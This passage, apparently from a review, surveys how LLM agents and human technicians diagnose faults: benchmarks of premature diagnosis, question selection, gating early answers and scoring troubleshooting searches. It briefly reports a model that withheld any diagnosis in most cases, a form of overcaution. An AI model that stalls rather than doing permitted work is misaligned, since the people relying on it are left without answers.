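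The nine models in the main experiment differed greatly in how often they submitted a diagnosis before the point of sufficiency. Kimi-K2.5 did so in 15.8% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 99.1%. For each early submission, Feng and colleagues then gave the same model all the evidence up to the point of sufficiency, in a new conversation without its earlier answer, and measured the probability it assigned to each candidate diagnosis. Where the early answer had been wrong, the models now ranked the right diagnosis first in 49.2% to 78.4% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 10% for random guessing.

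Only the evidence had changed between the two measurements. A model that could not interpret fungal threads in the ear would have gained little from being shown them. So in the cases where the model now ranked the right diagnosis first, it already had the necessary knowledge, and its error was ending the case before seeing the evidence it needed. Stopping early does not explain the other 21.6–50.8% of wrong early answers, where the model still ranked a wrong diagnosis first when the evidence was sufficient.

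To test decisions as well as rankings, Feng and colleagues reran the cases with early submissions and blocked any answer before the point of sufficiency. After that point, the model could answer or keep waiting. Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 32.6% to 62.3%. A real clinic could not use this method directly, because nobody there knows in advance which result will settle the case. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) similarly reports that deferring the diagnostic question brought accuracy close to what models achieved with all the information at once, whereas presenting laboratory results early led to premature answers.

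Feng and colleagues' benchmark may somewhat overestimate the share of errors due to stopping. Language models helped filter the cases and marked when there was enough information for a diagnosis, so cases that baffle language models were probably excluded. The reports are also published, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

When Feng and colleagues let seven of the models reason before each decision, the models submitted diagnoses too early more often, in 94.1–99.7% of cases. Qwen3.8-27B's rate of early submission rose from 36.6% to 94.1%, and the share of its submitted diagnoses that were correct fell from 72.9% to 36.8%. Perhaps reasoning at length about a few symptoms tends to lead to a conclusion, but the experiment did not test why this happened.

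Shuffling the evidence before the point of sufficiency also changed the outcome in 29.0–52.9% of cases. When the model reached that point in both versions, the outcomes differed in at most 20.6% of cases, which suggests that much of the effect came from the model stopping early. A patient who mentions the most striking symptom first may therefore get a different diagnosis from one who mentions it last.

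Claude Opus 4.8, which Feng and colleagues tested separately, had the opposite problem. It submitted early in only 11.3% of cases but never answered in 59.8%, so it diagnosed 34.2% of cases correctly. Telling every model to be more cautious would probably help Qwen3-8B and make Claude worse.

### Choosing what to ask

The models in that benchmark received the evidence without having to ask for it. Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, tested whether models could obtain it themselves. Their benchmark, EviMed, breaks each of 1,000 cases into single facts. The model has up to 16 turns in which to question a simulated patient, request examinations or give a diagnosis. Besides the diagnosis, Long and colleagues score the information coverage rate:

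coverage = relevant facts collected / all relevant facts in the case

Success fell by about 20 percentage points on average, across ten models, when they had to collect the facts instead of receiving them at the start. These are the averages for four of the models over EviMed's five sets of cases:

| Model | Success with all facts supplied | Coverage when asking | Success when asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
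| GPT-5 | 81.0% | 43.9% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.9% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 70.8% | 56.1% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% | 50.1% | 22.3% |

GPT-5-mini diagnosed better than DeepSeek when given a full set of facts but worse when it had to ask for them, probably because it collected fewer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, collected more facts than either GPT-5 model but could make little use of them.

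Long and colleagues then divided the work between two models. One asks the questions, while the other proposes a diagnosis, checks whether the facts support it, and sends the first model to collect any that are missing. With Qwen2.5-7B asking and GPT-5-mini diagnosing, success averaged 58.2%. It was 51.5% with GPT-5-mini in both roles, and only 27.1% with GPT-5-mini asking and Qwen2.5-7B diagnosing. So reasoning from evidence and collecting it are at least partly separate abilities.

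Coverage is a crude measure of good questioning, though, because it counts every relevant fact equally. Someone who found the one decisive fact with the first question would score badly on it. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, take the other approach and look for the question with the highest expected information gain, the measure Marta could use to choose where to put her meter. They tested it mainly on the game of 20 Questions. Suppose the model is trying to identify a person and already knows that he is male and was born in the 20th century:

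1. The model lists people who might fit, such as Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley. It checks each one against the answers so far, and the program drops any that contradict them. The rest get equal probabilities.
2. The model proposes several questions that might divide the list.
3. For each question, the model estimates how likely each answer would be if each person on the list were the right one. The program uses these estimates to calculate the expected information gain.
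4. The program asks the question with the highest gain, records the answer and starts again.

With reliable checks, the gain was simply the uncertainty about the result. People's answers are less definite, so the program has to subtract the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew who the person was. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with made-up figures, in bits:

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the person were known | Gain |
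| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was he born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The answer to the last question would hardly help to identify Barack Obama, because knowing that he is the person would hardly help anyone predict it. The first column alone doesn't show this weakness, and on that column the question looks almost as good as the one about Europe. "Has the machine seemed slow lately?" has the same weakness if an operator would be equally likely to answer yes whichever part had failed.

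GPT-4o identified 45 of 100 animals when it made up its own questions and 93 when it used BED-LLM. Across all the models and categories, the average improvement was 37.4 percentage points. But when Choudhury and colleagues left out the step that removes candidates that contradict earlier answers, GPT-4o's score fell to 25, lower than when it made up its own questions. Without that step, the method may choose questions that separate the wrong hypotheses from each other but don't help find the right one.

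Choudhury and colleagues also tested the method on people's taste in films, but not on faults or diseases. It would have to change for those uses because it gives every candidate the same probability. This is reasonable in a guessing game, but in troubleshooting it ignores failure rates.

### Debugging a circuit with a chatbot

Hu and Ash (2026), in *Chat Debugging*, studied how students troubleshoot real circuits with a chatbot when the students have to take the measurements themselves. In a practical exam, third-year engineering students at Oklahoma State University had 30 minutes to find and fix the fault in a circuit. They were allowed to use a chatbot, and Hu and Ash analysed 17 of the conversations. Hu and Ash drew on several models of human troubleshooting, including the four subtasks of Schaafstal and her co-authors. They expected the AI to be strongest at generating hypotheses and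 narrowing the search, while the student observed, measured and repaired.

The conversations Hu and Ash reproduce mostly follow this division of labour. The students opened with a problem and handled the circuit, while the chatbot suggested possible causes and sometimes chose the next check, usually by asking for a photograph. Hu and Ash don't count how often each side led. Some students relied on the chatbot for much more than hypotheses. One asked what output the amplifier should produce, which is part of describing the problem, because nobody can recognise a symptom without knowing the expected output.

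ChatGPT's first suggestions often included the true cause. One student uploaded photographs of an amplifier whose transistor lacked the steady voltage it needs to work properly. ChatGPT listed four possible problems, and the fourth was correct. The student then asked about one of the transistor's connections. ChatGPT replied that it was fine, but the student kept suspecting the wiring until time ran out. The student could have tested the fourth suggestion directly by measuring the steady voltage at the transistor's input.

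Almost all of the chatbots' factual errors came after they analysed an image. In one photograph, a black clip lay across the positive rail of a circuit board but was attached to the negative one. ChatGPT reported that the clip was on the wrong rail and told the student to move it. In another case, the board was wired correctly and the fault was in the settings of the oscilloscope, the instrument that displays the signal. ChatGPT misread the photograph and wrote that it was "99% confident" that the student had connected the wrong pins. It asked for a second photograph, misread that as well, and treated it as confirmation of its diagnosis.

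The second photograph was a poor check because it relied on the chatbot's weak ability to read images, just as the first had. Testing the connections with a meter would have been an independent check. The student and the chatbot also hadn't confirmed the symptom. The amplifier was in fact amplifying normally, and comparing the reading with one from another instrument might have shown this before anyone suspected the wiring.

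The study used 17 conversations from students who had volunteered to use a chatbot, so it cannot show how common these mistakes are or whether the chatbots helped overall. But it does identify a problem that doesn't appear with simulated patients, who answer from a written record and so nearly always give accurate evidence. An agent working with a real person has to allow for bad photographs, misread instruments and wrong descriptions.

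### Whether findings from medicine apply to machines

The tendency to settle early on a diagnosis probably carries over. Agents repairing online services also stopped at the first plausible anomaly, even though they could inspect the system freely. The best direct evidence on advice about machines comes from *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026), which used 100 electrical, hydraulic and mechanical problems from internet forums, all with a solution reported by the user. An AI simulated the user and based its answers on what the original user had written before the solution appeared.

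Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.5 out of 100 (95% confidence interval 58.5–76.0) when it reasoned about the problem without asking questions, and 72.8 (66.8–79.8) when it could ask them. The intervals overlap considerably, so the benefit of asking is uncertain. The model often listed a better explanation than the one it chose. If someone who knew the answers had picked the best explanation from each list, the version that asked no questions would have scored 81.0.

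This looks like the pattern in medicine, but it does not show that the model stopped too soon. Marozzo and Liò point out that the model may have lacked the evidence it needed to choose the right cause, or may have had it and chosen badly. Feng and colleagues' method could distinguish these possibilities. A researcher would mark the point in each forum thread where the observations became sufficient, give the model everything up to that point, and check whether it chose the right cause.

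Lack of knowledge may be a bigger obstacle with machines than in medicine. Diseases are much the same everywhere, and the medical literature describes them in detail, while a packing line may have been modified three times by people who wrote nothing down. A model could wait for all the evidence about such a line and still be unable to interpret it. But a machine often has a diagram and a list of normal readings, which an agent can use to guide someone through a topographic search.

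The harm done by an early answer also varies. Blocking early answers gave Qwen3-32B about 30 more correct diagnoses per 100 affected cases. With that gain, waiting is worthwhile if it takes less than 30% of the time that a wrong diagnosis would waste. If a wrong diagnosis means two weeks of the wrong treatment, that allows about four days of further tests. If it means spending 30 minutes swapping a part and swapping it back, that allows nine minutes of questions. Feng and colleagues' benchmark had no penalty for waiting for more evidence, so an early answer that counts as a mistake there could be a sensible first attempt at a repair if the part is cheap and the owner can tell whether the swap worked.

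## Teaching technicians and instructing agents to diagnose first

Novice technicians and LLM agents both tend to commit to an explanation too early. Trainers and engineers have tried to correct this, usually by giving them a procedure, better knowledge of the system, or both. When they get both, it is hard to tell which one caused any improvement.

### Structured troubleshooting

Schaafstal and colleagues based their training method, structured troubleshooting, on the same two observational studies as their list of subtasks. The method combines a general strategy with a description of the particular equipment. The strategy runs from describing the problem to evaluating the repair and is the same for any equipment. The description divides the equipment by function in several layers.

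For Marta's conveyor, the top layer might have four blocks: power supply, control cabinet, drive, and belt with rollers. A trainee asks whether each block is working. Marta's observations would probably rule out the first two blocks, and the stiff roller points to the last. The trainee turns to the next layer, which divides that last block into belt, rollers and bearings, only after checking all four.

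The layers leave the trainee with fewer suspects to consider at once, though they don't necessarily save any checks. Suppose a machine has 64 parts in a chain, arranged as four blocks of four units with four parts each. Half-splitting takes two checks per layer, or six in all, the same as half-splitting the whole chain at once. But with layers the trainee never has more than four suspects at a time, and at the top layer needs to know only what each block should output.

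Technicians trained in this way solved twice as many malfunctions as those with traditional training, and took less time. Schaafstal and colleagues also found that the new method took less time to teach, so extra hours of instruction cannot explain the result. *Structured Troubleshooting* (2002), a related conference paper, reports that traditional training could be a third shorter with no loss of performance.

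The study compared whole courses. The new course taught a strategy, supplied layered descriptions and was closer to the technicians' jobs, and any of these could have produced much of the gain. The result is good evidence for the new course as a whole, but it doesn't show that the gain came from the order of the steps.

### Strategy without knowledge of the system

The same group had earlier tried strategic help on its own. *Training of systematic diagnosis* describes two studies on training naval maintenance technicians. In one, novices had trouble recalling relevant knowledge when they needed it, for example to think of possible causes. They also lost track of where they were in the diagnosis and what to do next. The researchers then built a computer system to guide novices through the process, but its strategic support did not help. They suggested that the novices may have lacked basic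 troubleshooting skills. For example, a novice who can't set up an oscilloscope, or doesn't know what it should show, will have trouble following advice to test the most likely cause.

Supplying knowledge without a strategy worked much better in another Dutch naval study, *Individual differences and the effects of an information aid*. Engineers who worked in frigate control centres tried to solve unfamiliar faults, and the number they solved correlated at 0.85 with how much they knew about the system. That could partly reflect general ability, since formal education also made a difference. The second experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the knowledge available. A simple help facility that made up for gaps in the engineers' knowledge raised correct solutions from 62% to 89%.

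The researchers took this as evidence against Morris and Rouse's conclusion that teaching the theory behind a system is less effective than training people in diagnostic procedures. Both findings could be right, because a course on thermodynamics does not teach an engineer what pressure to expect at a particular pump, and the engineer can use that knowledge without taking the course.

The Dutch results are consistent with the idea that a procedure works only when the person using it knows the system, but they don't establish it. The novices who got strategic help and the engineers who got facts worked on different faults, and the engineers probably had a workable procedure already. A proper test would split similar trainees into four groups and give each group the procedure, the knowledge, both or neither. If the idea is right, the procedure should help only the trainees who also have the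 knowledge.

The US Air Force's best-known attempt, a computer tutor called Sherlock, doesn't separate strategy from knowledge of the equipment either, because trainees practiced both together. The tutor was for technicians who maintained the stations used to test F-15 electronics. They worked through realistic simulated faults and could ask for hints. Sherlock's developers, Alan Lesgold and his colleagues, reported that after 20 to 25 hours trainees were about as good at troubleshooting the station as technicians with four more years of experience. This is a little less surprising given that hard faults are rare in ordinary work, and four years may include only a handful.

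### An agent that challenges its own diagnosis

For LLM agents, the procedure usually takes the form of a program that decides when to call the model and what to ask it. The Solution Investigator Agent of Marozzo and Liò is a detailed example. They illustrate it with an apartment's water pump that sometimes fails to start, because of a worn-out starting capacitor:

1. The model interviews the user, one question at a time, and proposes a cause. It asks only about things the user may already have noticed, not for new tests.
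2. In separate calls, the model lists possible causes from the original complaint alone and gives each a weight. It then goes through the interview answers in order, and the program adjusts the weights. An answer can also add a cause that was missing from the list.
3. Before it considers each answer, the model has to name a finding that would count against the leading cause. If that cause is a lasting blockage, for instance, normal flow once the pump is running would count against it.
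4. The program compares the interviewer's diagnosis with the one from the list. If one is a faulty pressure switch and the other a worn capacitor, it asks a question to separate them, such as whether the motor hums or stays silent when it fails to start. If the two agree, it looks for a rival that no answer has yet challenged.
5. Questioning ends after 20 questions, or earlier if no useful question or unchallenged rival remains. The interviewer's diagnosis stands unless a cited observation favours the other one and passes a separate check.

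The program is designed so that a single answer can at most double a cause's weight relative to a rival's. A cause that starts at 10%, against a single rival at 90%, would need seven favourable answers in a row to reach 90%, and the agent asked only 5.2 questions on average. The weights therefore rarely decide a case, and the final choice depends on the cited observations.

In a controlled comparison on the 100 forum problems, using the same underlying model, the agent scored 79.2 out of 100 (95% confidence interval 72.7–83.7), compared with 72.8 when the model reasoned and asked questions as it saw fit. The agent's extra questions probably don't explain the gain, since another version that asked five questions scored 72.3. The advantage was similar with two other models, at 6.2 and 7.7 points. The confidence intervals for the two scores overlap, and Marozzo and Liò don't give one for the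 difference.

They also removed parts of the agent one at a time:

| Version | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Complete agent | 79.2 |
| Without the separate list of causes | 72.8 |
| Without the search for contrary findings | 74.0 |
| Without follow-up questions | 75.0 |
| Without the final comparison of diagnoses | 76.0 |
| Without adding causes to the list | 76.5 |
| Without adjusting the weights | 78.5 |

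The losses add up to 22.4 points, far more than the agent's total lead over the simpler method, so the parts' effects must overlap. Keeping rival explanations in view and looking for evidence against the leading one seem to matter most, while how the weights are calculated seems to hardly matter. Smith's pilots who stopped at the artificial horizon lacked these same two habits.

Even the complete agent often had a better explanation on its list than the one it chose. Always choosing the best one on the list would have scored 89.2. Users can also mislead the agent. In ten cases, Marozzo and Liò added a plausible but wrong guess to the user's complaint, and the agent adopted that guess in two of them. They didn't run the same test on the simpler methods, so it's unclear whether the agent is harder to mislead than they are.

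### Blocking an early answer

The most direct remedy is to block premature diagnoses. Feng and colleagues used a method they call the Natural Gate, which blocks any diagnosis made before the point of sufficiency. It also removes each blocked diagnosis from the conversation. If the diagnosis stayed there, the model might justify it in later responses.

The comparison is well controlled because each case serves as its own control. A clinic could not use the gate itself, so Feng and colleagues also built a practical substitute with two main components. The first is a set of reference pages, compiled from other case reports, on the findings that distinguish easily confused diseases. The second is a review of each diagnosis the model proposes. In a separate call, the same model must explain why the evidence favours that diagnosis over its rivals, name anything still missing, and quote the patient's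 record. Ordinary software checks that the quotations are exact. If the review fails, the program waits for more evidence.

They tested the components separately and together on 200 cases, which comes close to the four-group experiment that nobody ran on the Dutch technicians. These are averages over five models:

| Added to the model | Answered too early | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 50.6% | 56.4% |
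| Review only | 41.0% | 62.2% |
| Reference pages only | 22.3% | 69.4% |
| Both | 16.6% | 74.3% |

The review added about 6 percentage points without the reference pages and 5 with them, so for these models the procedure's benefit did not depend on the extra knowledge. This only partly tests the inference about technicians, because the models already had a good deal of medical knowledge, whereas a novice may know almost nothing about the equipment.

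The knowledge in the reference pages made a bigger difference than the review, even to timing. On average, the pages reduced early answers by much more, although nothing in them blocks an answer. A model that has read which finding separates two diseases has a reason to wait for that finding. Arranging the same pages to show what rival diagnoses share and where they differ raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points over supplying them in their original form.

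The largest gain Feng and colleagues report needs more caution. Across the full benchmark, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 34.2% to 85.3%, mostly because the model stopped waiting indefinitely. On the 200 cases, the complete system raised its accuracy by 49 points, but 37.5 of those points came from showing the model only its last two actions and changing its answer format. Claude may have kept waiting partly because it was shown a history in which it had always waited.

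### Learning one particular system

Agents that repair online services need local knowledge, as the frigate engineers did. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that blamed a slowdown on network errors, whose counter had made the biggest jump. Anyone who knew the system would have ignored that counter, because it is always noisy under load. The real cause was an overloaded processor in one container, indicated by a smaller rise from almost nothing.

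Their remedy, OpsHarness, is a harness, meaning software that surrounds a general agent and supplies it with tools, knowledge and procedures. This one adds to its own knowledge as it is used:

1. During setup, the agent samples the system's data and writes a profile of its components and measurements.
2. For each incident, it works out when the trouble began, where it lies and what kind of fault it is, and checks different kinds of data against each other.
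3. After the incident, an engineer says whether the diagnosis was right and what the cause was.
4. The agent compares its successful and failed investigations and proposes new rules. A rule might say that the number of database sessions varies with load and is not enough for a diagnosis.
5. The program tests each proposal on a copy of the harness. It has to improve accuracy or cost on the cases it came from without making the other worse, and it must do no harm on a separate set of cases.

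Huang and colleagues compared this with the same agents working alone, on later incidents that the harness had not learned from. Averaged over four models, the agents alone ranked exactly the right cause first in 36.1% of cases. The harness's general procedure and system profile raised this to 41.4%, and experience of the particular system raised it further to 59.0%. Showing the agent three similar past investigations, without drawing any lessons from them, resulted in only 38.4%.

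Experience could also make the agent worse. When Huang and colleagues removed the tests in step 5 and accepted any rule that helped on its own cases, accuracy at the end of a long series of incidents was 33%, compared with 43% for a harness that learned nothing and 83% for the full version. In one cycle, after failing on several network faults, the agent made a rule to give network anomalies more weight. It then began to blame the network for processor and memory faults it had previously diagnosed correctly. This resembles the trouble Besnard found in expert technicians, whose learned associations misled them when the symptoms were unusual. Technicians seldom get to test a new rule of thumb on old cases before they use it.

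Most of the remaining errors came when the agent met a kind of fault for the first time. It could not rely on recognising patterns in those cases and had only the harness's general procedure to follow.

### Written debugging skills

Coding agents can also load a "skill", a text file with instructions for a certain kind of task. *Structured Debugging*, a skill on skills.sh from the Qwen Code project, requires the agent to write down a specific hypothesis before editing the code and to choose two or three places where that hypothesis predicts something visible. The agent then adds logging there, makes sure the output will be saved, runs the program and records the result in a file. It may apply a fix only when it can point to data that confirm the cause. After three rounds without progress, it should question its assumptions.

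Some of the advice goes beyond the usual cycle. The agent should log the data passing through the program as well as which functions ran, because correct code often fails on bad data. If the agent cannot reproduce a symptom that a user reports, it should look for differences between the user's computer and its own before deciding that the user is mistaken.

The debugging skill includes no comparison to support its claim that this is slower per attempt but "dramatically faster overall". The nearest controlled evidence is an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which telling an agent to reproduce the bug first hardly reduced needless edits unless the instruction also covered what to do if the bug was absent. The debugging skill specifies how a result should affect the next step, so it may work better than a simple instruction, but testing that would require running an agent on the same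 bugs with and without the skill.

A rule against any fix without confirmed evidence is also too strict for easy bugs, where trying a likely edit often takes less time than another check. But if the first idea about a hard bug is 10% likely to be right and each failed fix wastes 20 minutes, trying that idea wastes 18 minutes on average, so up to 18 minutes of logging is worthwhile. The skill is meant for hard bugs, but it may not be clear whether a bug is hard until the agent has started working on it.

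### What a gate costs

A gate delays every answer it blocks, including the right ones. In the Natural Gate experiment, many early answers were correct already:

| Model | Cases answered too early | Early answer was right | Wrong answer corrected | Right answer lost | Gain over all 1,050 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,041 | 10.4% | 47.7% | 2.5% | 44.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 384 | 47.1% | 38.8% | 3.1% | 13.0 points |
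| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 258 | 37.2% | 38.4% | 6.2% | 7.9 points |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 166 | 45.8% | 39.2% | 5.4% | 5.3 points |

For every 100 early answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the gate corrected about 39 and changed 3 from right to wrong. Another 44 were right both times, so the gate would only have delayed a correct diagnosis, and 14 were wrong both times. Feng and colleagues still count a correct early answer as a timing error, because the evidence did not yet justify it. That is reasonable for a dangerous treatment, but less so for a cheap one that is easy to stop. A gate can also leave a case unanswered, which happened in about a fifth of DeepSeek's gated cases.

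The gates that people can actually build have drawbacks. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) describes one that holds back a medical diagnosis until the patient has covered eight standard points, such as when the symptom began and where it is. Switching the gate on raised the average number of points covered from 2.4 to 6.7. The average stayed below eight mainly because some conversations reached their 15-turn limit first. A gate like this counts answers whether or not they could change the diagnosis, so some of those turns probably did nothing to improve it.

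Users notice the time that extra questions take. Ten technically trained users tried the Solution Investigator Agent on problems of their own and rated its time efficiency 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for a model that answered at once. They still preferred the investigator overall, by 4.5 to 3.0, though they could be patient because they had no stopped production line or waiting lorry to deal with.

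OpsHarness shows that a better procedure need not make each diagnosis much slower. It took 325 seconds per incident, compared with 317 for the bare agents, and used slightly less text, apparently because it made fewer false starts. However, each round of learning and testing between incidents uses about as much text as 22 diagnoses, so it is worthwhile only on a system that fails fairly often.

None of these experiments measured the harm a gate would do when the right first step is a mitigation. In the earlier rollback example, a gate that required a confirmed diagnosis before any intervention would lengthen the average outage from 23 minutes to 45. An engineer could avoid most of that delay by letting the agent save the logs and then immediately use a few tested, reversible mitigations, and by requiring a diagnosis only for changes that are hard to undo.

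## Scoring how a fault was found

Troubleshooters can reach the right answer by luck, or miss it after a careful search. Anyone who wants to know whether a person or an agent diagnoses before acting therefore has to score the search as well as the result. Take the packing plant's scale, whose signal passes through eight modules in a row. Module 5 is faulty, and two trainees each find it:

| Step | First trainee | Second trainee |
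| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Measures after module 4: good | Measures after module 4: good |
| 2 | Measures after module 6: bad | Measures after module 2: good |
| 3 | Measures after module 5: bad | Measures after module 6: bad |
| 4 | Replaces module 5 | Replaces module 5 |

Both trainees fixed the scale with three checks and one replacement. But the second trainee didn't need the reading after module 2, because the good signal after module 4 had already shown that the first four modules worked. This trainee also replaced module 5 when module 6 was just as likely to be faulty. A score based on success, time or the number of actions would not reflect either mistake.

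### AUTOMASTS and its judges

By 1954, researchers studying US Navy technicians' skills had a test that recorded enough to catch such mistakes. *Troubleshooting Assessment and Enhancement (TAE) Program* (Conner and Hassebrock, 1991) describes the test, which its developer, Bryan, called AUTOMASTS. Technicians worked on a symbolic version of the equipment. The machine that presented each problem logged every check and replacement in order, the time spent, and whether the technician solved the problem.

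The researchers wanted to turn these logs into a single score and needed a standard to check it against. They asked three judges with different backgrounds to sort the records from ten problems into five categories by "overall goodness of performance". The judges agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.91.

The researchers then compared the ratings with twelve measures calculated from the logs:

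- number of actions, average time and number of problems solved
- redundancy, errors and neutral actions
- first replacement effectiveness and a component replacement score
- direct clue actions, indirect clue actions, clue quality and proximity

Direct clue actions matched the judges best, with a correlation of 0.5. They did so better than first replacement effectiveness, which presumably measured how good the technician's first replacement was, although that sounds like the closest measure of whether the diagnosis came before the repair.

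A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation in the ratings (0.5² = 0.25). Disagreement among the judges can't explain much of the rest. If we take 0.91 as the reliability of their ratings, a perfect measure could have reached a correlation of about 0.95 (√0.91). So the judges recognised something in the records that none of the twelve measures captured alone. They may have been weighing several measures together, or reading the order of the steps, which a simple count doesn't record.

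Close agreement doesn't prove that the judges were right, either. They could probably see which problems a technician had solved, and may have rated a lucky search higher because it succeeded. They may also have shared a textbook idea of good troubleshooting. A judge who disliked redundant readings, for example, would have marked down Rasmussen's technicians at Risø, who took them to save time.

The researchers then combined the direct clue score with a written test of electronics knowledge and compared the result with school grades and months of experience. Nobody used the system on a larger scale.

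### The Navy's 1991 programme

More than thirty years later, the Navy still relied mostly on supervisors' opinions to judge how well its technicians could troubleshoot. Its Troubleshooting Assessment and Enhancement programme aimed to build an inexpensive computer test, starting with faults in a shipboard satellite communications system. Conner and Hassebrock reviewed the earlier research for the programme.

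They found that developers had seldom checked whether their tests measured what they were supposed to. Of 34 studies of job performance tests, which covered more than troubleshooting, only four reported concurrent validity, meaning how well scores matched another measure of performance taken at about the same time. Two reported content validity, meaning how well the test problems represented the job. The tests also often failed to tell experienced people from inexperienced ones.

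It is hard to measure how well people troubleshoot at work on a ship, which is the obvious standard for judging a troubleshooting test. Equipment breaks down unpredictably, so two technicians may face very different faults in a year. Planting the same faults for everyone would solve this, but it could be unsafe and would take out of service equipment that the ship needs to keep ready. Supervisors' ratings are easy to collect but have many weaknesses. Conner and Hassebrock concluded that it might be necessary to use several imperfect standards together.

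For the search itself, they listed measures that Henneman and Rouse had used in 1984. Several of these depend on the set of faults still consistent with the readings so far. A redundant action doesn't make this set smaller. An unnecessary action is a check made when only one fault remains in the set. A replacement is premature if another module is still under suspicion, as module 6 was when the second trainee replaced module 5. By these definitions, the second trainee made one redundant check and one premature replacement, and the first made neither mistake.

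Henneman and Rouse allowed that replacing a part prematurely could be acceptable, as it often is with a plug-in part. They also recorded the cost of each kind of action, so a scorer could distinguish premature replacements of cheap parts from those of expensive ones.

Henneman and Rouse found three groups of measures that rose and fell together: errors, inefficiency and time. The inefficiency group is somewhat suspect because people scored high on it by taking many acceptable actions and making few premature replacements, which suggests that the same people looked both thorough and slow. A test that rewarded only short searches could therefore reward people for making repairs too early.

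This is a good reason to measure and analyse outcomes and process separately, which is one of Conner and Hassebrock's main recommendations. They accepted that a single combined score is useful for selecting people, but thought it could hide what went wrong. They also quote Mallory and Elliott's warning in *Measuring Troubleshooting Skills Using Hardware-Free Simulation* (1978) that a pass/fail test can be valid and reliable without showing why people failed. Two trainees who fail may need different teaching if one can't read an oscilloscope and the other never lists the possible causes.

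The programme still planned to produce a combined score, and Conner and Hassebrock proposed a way to find out what experts value. Each judge would rate about 50 summaries of troubleshooting performances, which would show figures such as the number of invalid checks and the time per check. The judge would then divide 100 points among these figures according to how much each one mattered. A statistical analysis of the ratings would show how much weight the judge had actually given each figure.

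In earlier studies of this kind, the weights experts said they used often differed considerably from the weights they actually used, much as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted. Someone designing a score should therefore have experts rate real records rather than list what they look for, since such a list could be misleading. The plan was also to correlate technicians' combined scores with instructors' ratings or with the technicians' performance on the real equipment.

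### Recording the reason for each step

Even a complete log of checks and replacements leaves out why the technician made them. Hall and colleagues describe a US Air Force interview method that records these reasons too. At every step, the interviewer records the precursor (the reason for acting), action, result and interpretation, which give the method its name, PARI.

Suppose two technicians are working on the cooling pump with the clogged strainer:

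| | First technician | Second technician |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precursor | The strainer may be clogged, which would make the pressure after it low | This gauge is the easiest to reach |
| Action | Reads the gauge after the strainer | Reads the gauge after the strainer |
| Result | 0.5 bar below atmospheric | 0.5 bar below atmospheric |
| Interpretation | The pressure before the strainer was good, so the strainer is blocked | The pressure is wrong, so the pump is failing |

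AUTOMASTS would have logged the same check for both technicians. The PARI record shows that the first was testing a hypothesis and the second misread a useful result, which a teacher would need to know.

The interviewer asks the same questions during every problem so researchers can compare novices with experts and one job with another. Afterwards, the experts review their solutions and explain their decisions in more detail. The Air Force wanted this detail because it was asking its maintenance crews to work across several specialties. Technicians who know the reason for each step, rather than only a fixed procedure, may be able to adapt when the equipment does something unfamiliar.

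PARI needs two experts and an interviewer for each problem, so testing hundreds of technicians with it would be expensive. It also depends on what people can report about their own thinking. An agent's trajectory already contains the action and result of every step, and its written reasoning often includes something like a precursor and an interpretation. But that reasoning may not be what led the agent to act, so the newer scores for agents mostly use only the recorded actions and results.

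### Which facts an agent established

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, score the evidence that an agent collects before it names a fault. Their benchmark has 754 cases in two applications, an online shop and a train-ticket service. For each case, they planted a fault in a live Kubernetes cluster, confirmed that it caused the intended symptoms, and recorded the cluster's answers to hundreds of possible queries. The agent investigates by requesting these recorded answers, so it can't change anything in the cluster, but every agent sees the same incident.

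An agent can find a fault by several good routes, so comparing its steps with one expert's list of commands would be unfair. Wang and colleagues instead wrote an evidence graph for each case. The graph lists the facts that would support the diagnosis and shows which are alternatives and which should come first. Each case has about three facts, with about three ways on average to establish each one.

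In one case, requests to a currency service fail. Kubernetes decides where to send requests by matching labels, and the routing rule for this service asks for programs with the label "env=production". The running copies don't have that label, so the requests have nowhere to go. The graph contains four facts:

- **A:** the routing rule has no running copies to send requests to
- **B:** the rule requires the label
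- **C:** the running copies lack the label
- **D:** the application's configuration file shows both the required label and its absence

The evidence is complete if the agent has established A and either D or both B and C. The agent gets the same credit whether it learns B from a description of the routing rule or from a detailed list of such rules.

Partial credit works from the inside out. Where the graph requires several things together, the score is their average, and where it offers alternatives, the score is the best of them. Suppose an agent establishes A and B, never looks at the labels on the running copies, and still names the right fault:

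1. B and C together score (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, because the agent established only B.
2. The alternative, D, scores 0, so the better of the two is 0.5.
3. A scores 1, so the agent's coverage is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

The agent's diagnosis counts as correct, but its evidence counts as incomplete. An agent that established A, B and C, or A and D, would have a coverage of 1 and complete evidence. Extra checks don't lower either score, and a separate score reflects the order in which the agent established the facts.

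Wang and colleagues tested eleven models, most of them now old. These are the results for three of them on the online shop:

| | GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct diagnosis | 68% | 72% | 42% |
| Complete evidence | 39% | 64% | 55% |
| Correct diagnosis, incomplete evidence | 33.1% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| Wrong diagnosis, complete evidence | 3.9% | 8.0% | 21.7% |
| Average number of steps | 5.6 | 7.0 | 14.2 |
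| Share of checks that repeated an earlier one | 0% | 1% | 26% |

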